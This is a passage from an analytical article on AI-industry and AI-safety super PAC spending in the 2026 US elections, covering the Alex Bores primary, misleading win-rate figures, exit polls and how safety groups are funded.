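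The network spent about $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked him for, among other things, having worked at the data company Palantir. Groups that favour AI safety spent about $19 million to support him, according to Fortune (2026). Other reports put Public First's contribution at $13 million to $15 million. Fortune's figure is probably higher because it includes other groups.

Bores lost on 23 June with about 35% of the vote to 39% for Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. AI money is only one possible reason. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that Lasher had support from Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, as well as at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's came to about $18 million on Lasher's side, close to the $19 million that safety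 groups spent on Bores.

The attacks may even have helped Bores, because they let him campaign as an enemy of the AI industry. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published the day before the vote, argued that the crypto industry's strategy did not work for AI, and Bores did gain support after the attacks began. But Public First was also promoting him with a larger budget, so it is unclear which network caused the rise. The margin was about four points, so either network could have changed the result, though it is also possible that neither did.

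Leading the Future's campaign against Bores was meant to influence people who had not yet decided whether to support AI regulation, so its success depends mostly on what they did next. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and told AI companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from them. Two other state legislators known for AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help. Other politicians may have stayed quiet to avoid being targeted as Bores was, but this is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

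The primary also made it harder for Leading the Future to raise money. Brockman had already given $25 million in 2026, but backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected strongly to the campaign against Bores. They could not vote Brockman out, but he needed to keep working with them. The investor Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the super PAC's donors, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

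Opponents also tried to make the money a reason to vote against a candidate. The progressive group Demand Progress set up AI Money Watch, a website that shows voters which candidates Leading the Future has supported, according to Common Dreams. If voters dislike the donor enough, accepting its help can lose a candidate more votes than the advertisements gain.

### Why 41 out of 48 is misleading

On a simple count of victories, Leading the Future did much better than Public First:

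41 ÷ 48 ≈ 85%

10 ÷ 17 ≈ 59%

Two of Leading the Future's 48 races were still uncalled, so its final win rate could be as high as 90%. But it gave money to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI. These candidates would almost certainly have won anyway, so their victories can't be used to judge what the money achieved.

The crypto industry provides the clearest worked example. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated races that its candidate was likely to win from competitive ones:

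| Fairshake's races | Won | Out of | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Both | 84 | 92 | 91% |

A super PAC can raise its success rate almost as high as it wants by backing enough candidates who are certain to win. Leading the Future's 41 wins from 48 candidates could therefore reflect very different records in close races. If 30 of the candidates were certain to win, it won 11 of the other 18 races, or 61%. If 40 were certain, it won only 1 of the other 8.

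Both networks mostly avoided close races in November. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. By then, Leading the Future had spent just $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that 31% of that $7.4 million, or about $2.3 million, went to competitive races. One explanation is that candidates in close races no longer wanted help from an unpopular industry. Another is that Leading the Future never thought general elections were worth the money. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group considered primaries better for making candidates known and shaping their views on AI, and it spent $27.38 million on them.

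Several close races in which the networks did spend money, some of it only in the primary, had results by mid-November:

| Race | What the network did | Winner in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future backed Darline Graham (Republican) | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | Democrat |
| Montana, House | Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint (Republican) | Democrat |
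| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) in the primaries | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First opposed Gabe Evans (Republican) | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First backed Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First backed Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Republican |

Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of its four races and Public First in two of its three. Seven races are too few to show which network spent its money better. Party predicted the results much better, since Democrats won six of the seven.

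White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that by the morning after the election, the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with results. All nine losing candidates were Republicans. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, but $64 million of the losing-side spending was crypto money in the Ohio race. Without Ohio, they would have spent more on winners than on losers.

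### Darline Graham and the national swing

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a close race. As her seat came into danger, the network's Republican arm, American Mission, and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent a combined $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and promised greater protection for children online. Andrews won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

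Many people concluded that AI had helped decide the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "just kryptonite for a campaign" and Carson saying Graham's defeat showed that being in favour of data centres "can't help you". Both had reasons to say so, since Bores had lost after the industry spent money to defeat him and Carson raises money to oppose the industry.

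The Democrats had plenty of other advantages. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The same article reports that the main Republican super PAC for the Senate spent more than $558 million and lost its five most expensive races. Compared with that spending, $4.8 million of AI money in one state was unlikely to make much difference for or against Graham.

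Sherrod Brown's two elections also suggest that the national mood mattered more than super PAC money. He lost in 2024, when Fairshake spent more than $40 million against him, but won in the same state in 2026, even though crypto groups spent more, $64 million, to keep him out. Brown campaigned on voters' unease about data centres in 2026, so AI may have contributed to his victory, but so may other changes since 2024.

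If voters had been punishing politicians for siding with the AI industry, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, where most Republicans backed by either network lost. This evidence is imperfect because most voters probably did not know which network had paid for what. A better test would be whether Democrats who campaigned on AI improved more on their party's previous results than Democrats in similar districts who did not. Rutinel, who beat a sitting congressman, would belong in the first group because he made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. But one victory in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere is not enough to show that campaigning on AI helped.

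### What the exit polls asked

Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do more harm than good to society, according to NDTV Profit, but someone can expect AI to do harm and still base their vote on petrol prices. In a combined question on AI and data centres, 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. That comes closer to measuring whether AI changed votes, but it relies on people to explain their own choices. A loyal Democrat could call AI a major factor even if she has never considered voting Republican.

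HR NEWS noted in October that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Gold cites a 2025 Pew survey in which nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Voters can act on a shared concern only if the candidates differ on it. If both candidates promise to protect children from chatbots, two-thirds of the electorate could distrust AI without affecting the result.

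AI probably lost Republicans some votes, particularly where data centres were a local issue, but changed the winner in few races, if any. Any race it did decide was most likely one of the closest. This estimate deserves moderate confidence, because nobody has yet compared districts in the way needed to test it.

Politicians may still act as though AI had decided the election. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear being on the wrong side of voters much more than they fear pro-AI spending. Politicians respond to what they expect to happen at the next election, so an exaggerated account of 2026 could help campaigners as much as a true one, at least until 2028.

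### What Democrats have promised

The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so its members have only made promises so far. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants his party to put protecting people from "AI billionaires" near the top of its agenda. Senator Ed Markey expects to issue many subpoenas. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and had Public First's support in her primary, promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal standards for generative AI.

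Investigations will be easier than legislation. A party with a majority in one chamber can hold hearings and require companies to hand over documents, which could bring out the kind of evidence that worried employees have so far given to journalists anonymously. A law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats have 56 seats:

60 − 56 = 4 Republicans

Overriding a veto from Trump would take at least 11 Republican senators. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to the Senate's 60-vote requirement. The network can block a bill by keeping 41 senators opposed, while Public First must help build a majority in both chambers. Leading the Future's spending on safe incumbents may therefore be more useful than its results in close races suggest, if those incumbents are later responsive to it.

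It is unclear whether the politicians the network supported will back its position. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed preserving American innovation, which is closer to the network's position. Both could vote for a mild national law that overrides stricter state ones. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

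### Money behind the campaigners

Campaigners for AI safety also depend on AI wealth. HR NEWS reports that Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit side of the Public First network. Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, but the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million in one quarter to the super PAC supporting Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Even if none of that came from Anthropic, a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on elections.

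The objection to such funding is that a movement will avoid demands its donors dislike. A group that relies on Anthropic can easily support audits, which Anthropic also supports, but would risk its budget by asking the government to stop Anthropic's next training run. The group's managers can see this risk without any threat from the company. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to charity create a similar problem. Those shares are worth more the faster the company grows, so a campaign that relied on them would reduce its own future funding if it slowed that growth.

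Some donors, however, have opposed Leading the Future even though their own past or present bosses fund it. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives formed in June to fight the network, has received money from current and former OpenAI employees and from John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The group had nearly $400,000 at the end of June and later spent more than $1 million against Flint in Montana and Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman. Both lost, though Flint was a Republican running in a bad year for the party.

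Campaigners who accept large gifts argue that the industry has far more money and that refusing the gifts would only weaken its opponents. Axios found in July that safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising, and companies employ most of the lobbyists who work on AI in Washington. The argument is less convincing for elections, because Public First spent more on the midterms than Leading the Future did, by the two networks' own figures. Both networks also drew on money from people who profit from AI, so the midterms were not a contest between the industry and the public. Politicians can see from Public First's spending that some rich donors want regulation, which is useful to campaigners, but they cannot see from it how many voters do.

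Protest groups get much less. PauseAI operated in more than 15 countries on under $600,000 in its first three years, and in 2026 it appealed for donations because it had enough money to last only until October. Leading the Future spent about 13 times as much on opposing Bores:

$8 million ÷ $600,000 ≈ 13

A group with so little money has trouble keeping experienced staff. One large donor could transform it, but it might have to close if that donor later left. Pull the Plug has an anonymous backer, so its independence is difficult to judge. Outsiders cannot check whether this person has a stake in an AI company. The donor may have good reasons for privacy and may ask for nothing in return, but a group that wants AI developers to answer to the public will find the secrecy hard to defend.

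Small donations would make campaign groups less dependent on any one person. If 2,000 of PauseAI's supporters each gave $10 a month, it would have $240,000 a year, more than it has averaged so far. Raising money this way is slow, and people who sign up after an alarming news story may cancel once they stop thinking about it. James Talarico had a national network of small donors when he won a Senate seat in Texas, where Elon Musk had spent about $205 million supporting his opponent. But Talarico was a major party's nominee in a famous race, whereas PauseAI would be asking for money from people who mostly haven't heard of it.

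Small donors also help a campaign show how many people support it, which one rich donor cannot do. A group with 500 regular donors in a congressional district can tell its representative that 500 constituents care enough about AI to pay for a campaign, and most of them can vote.
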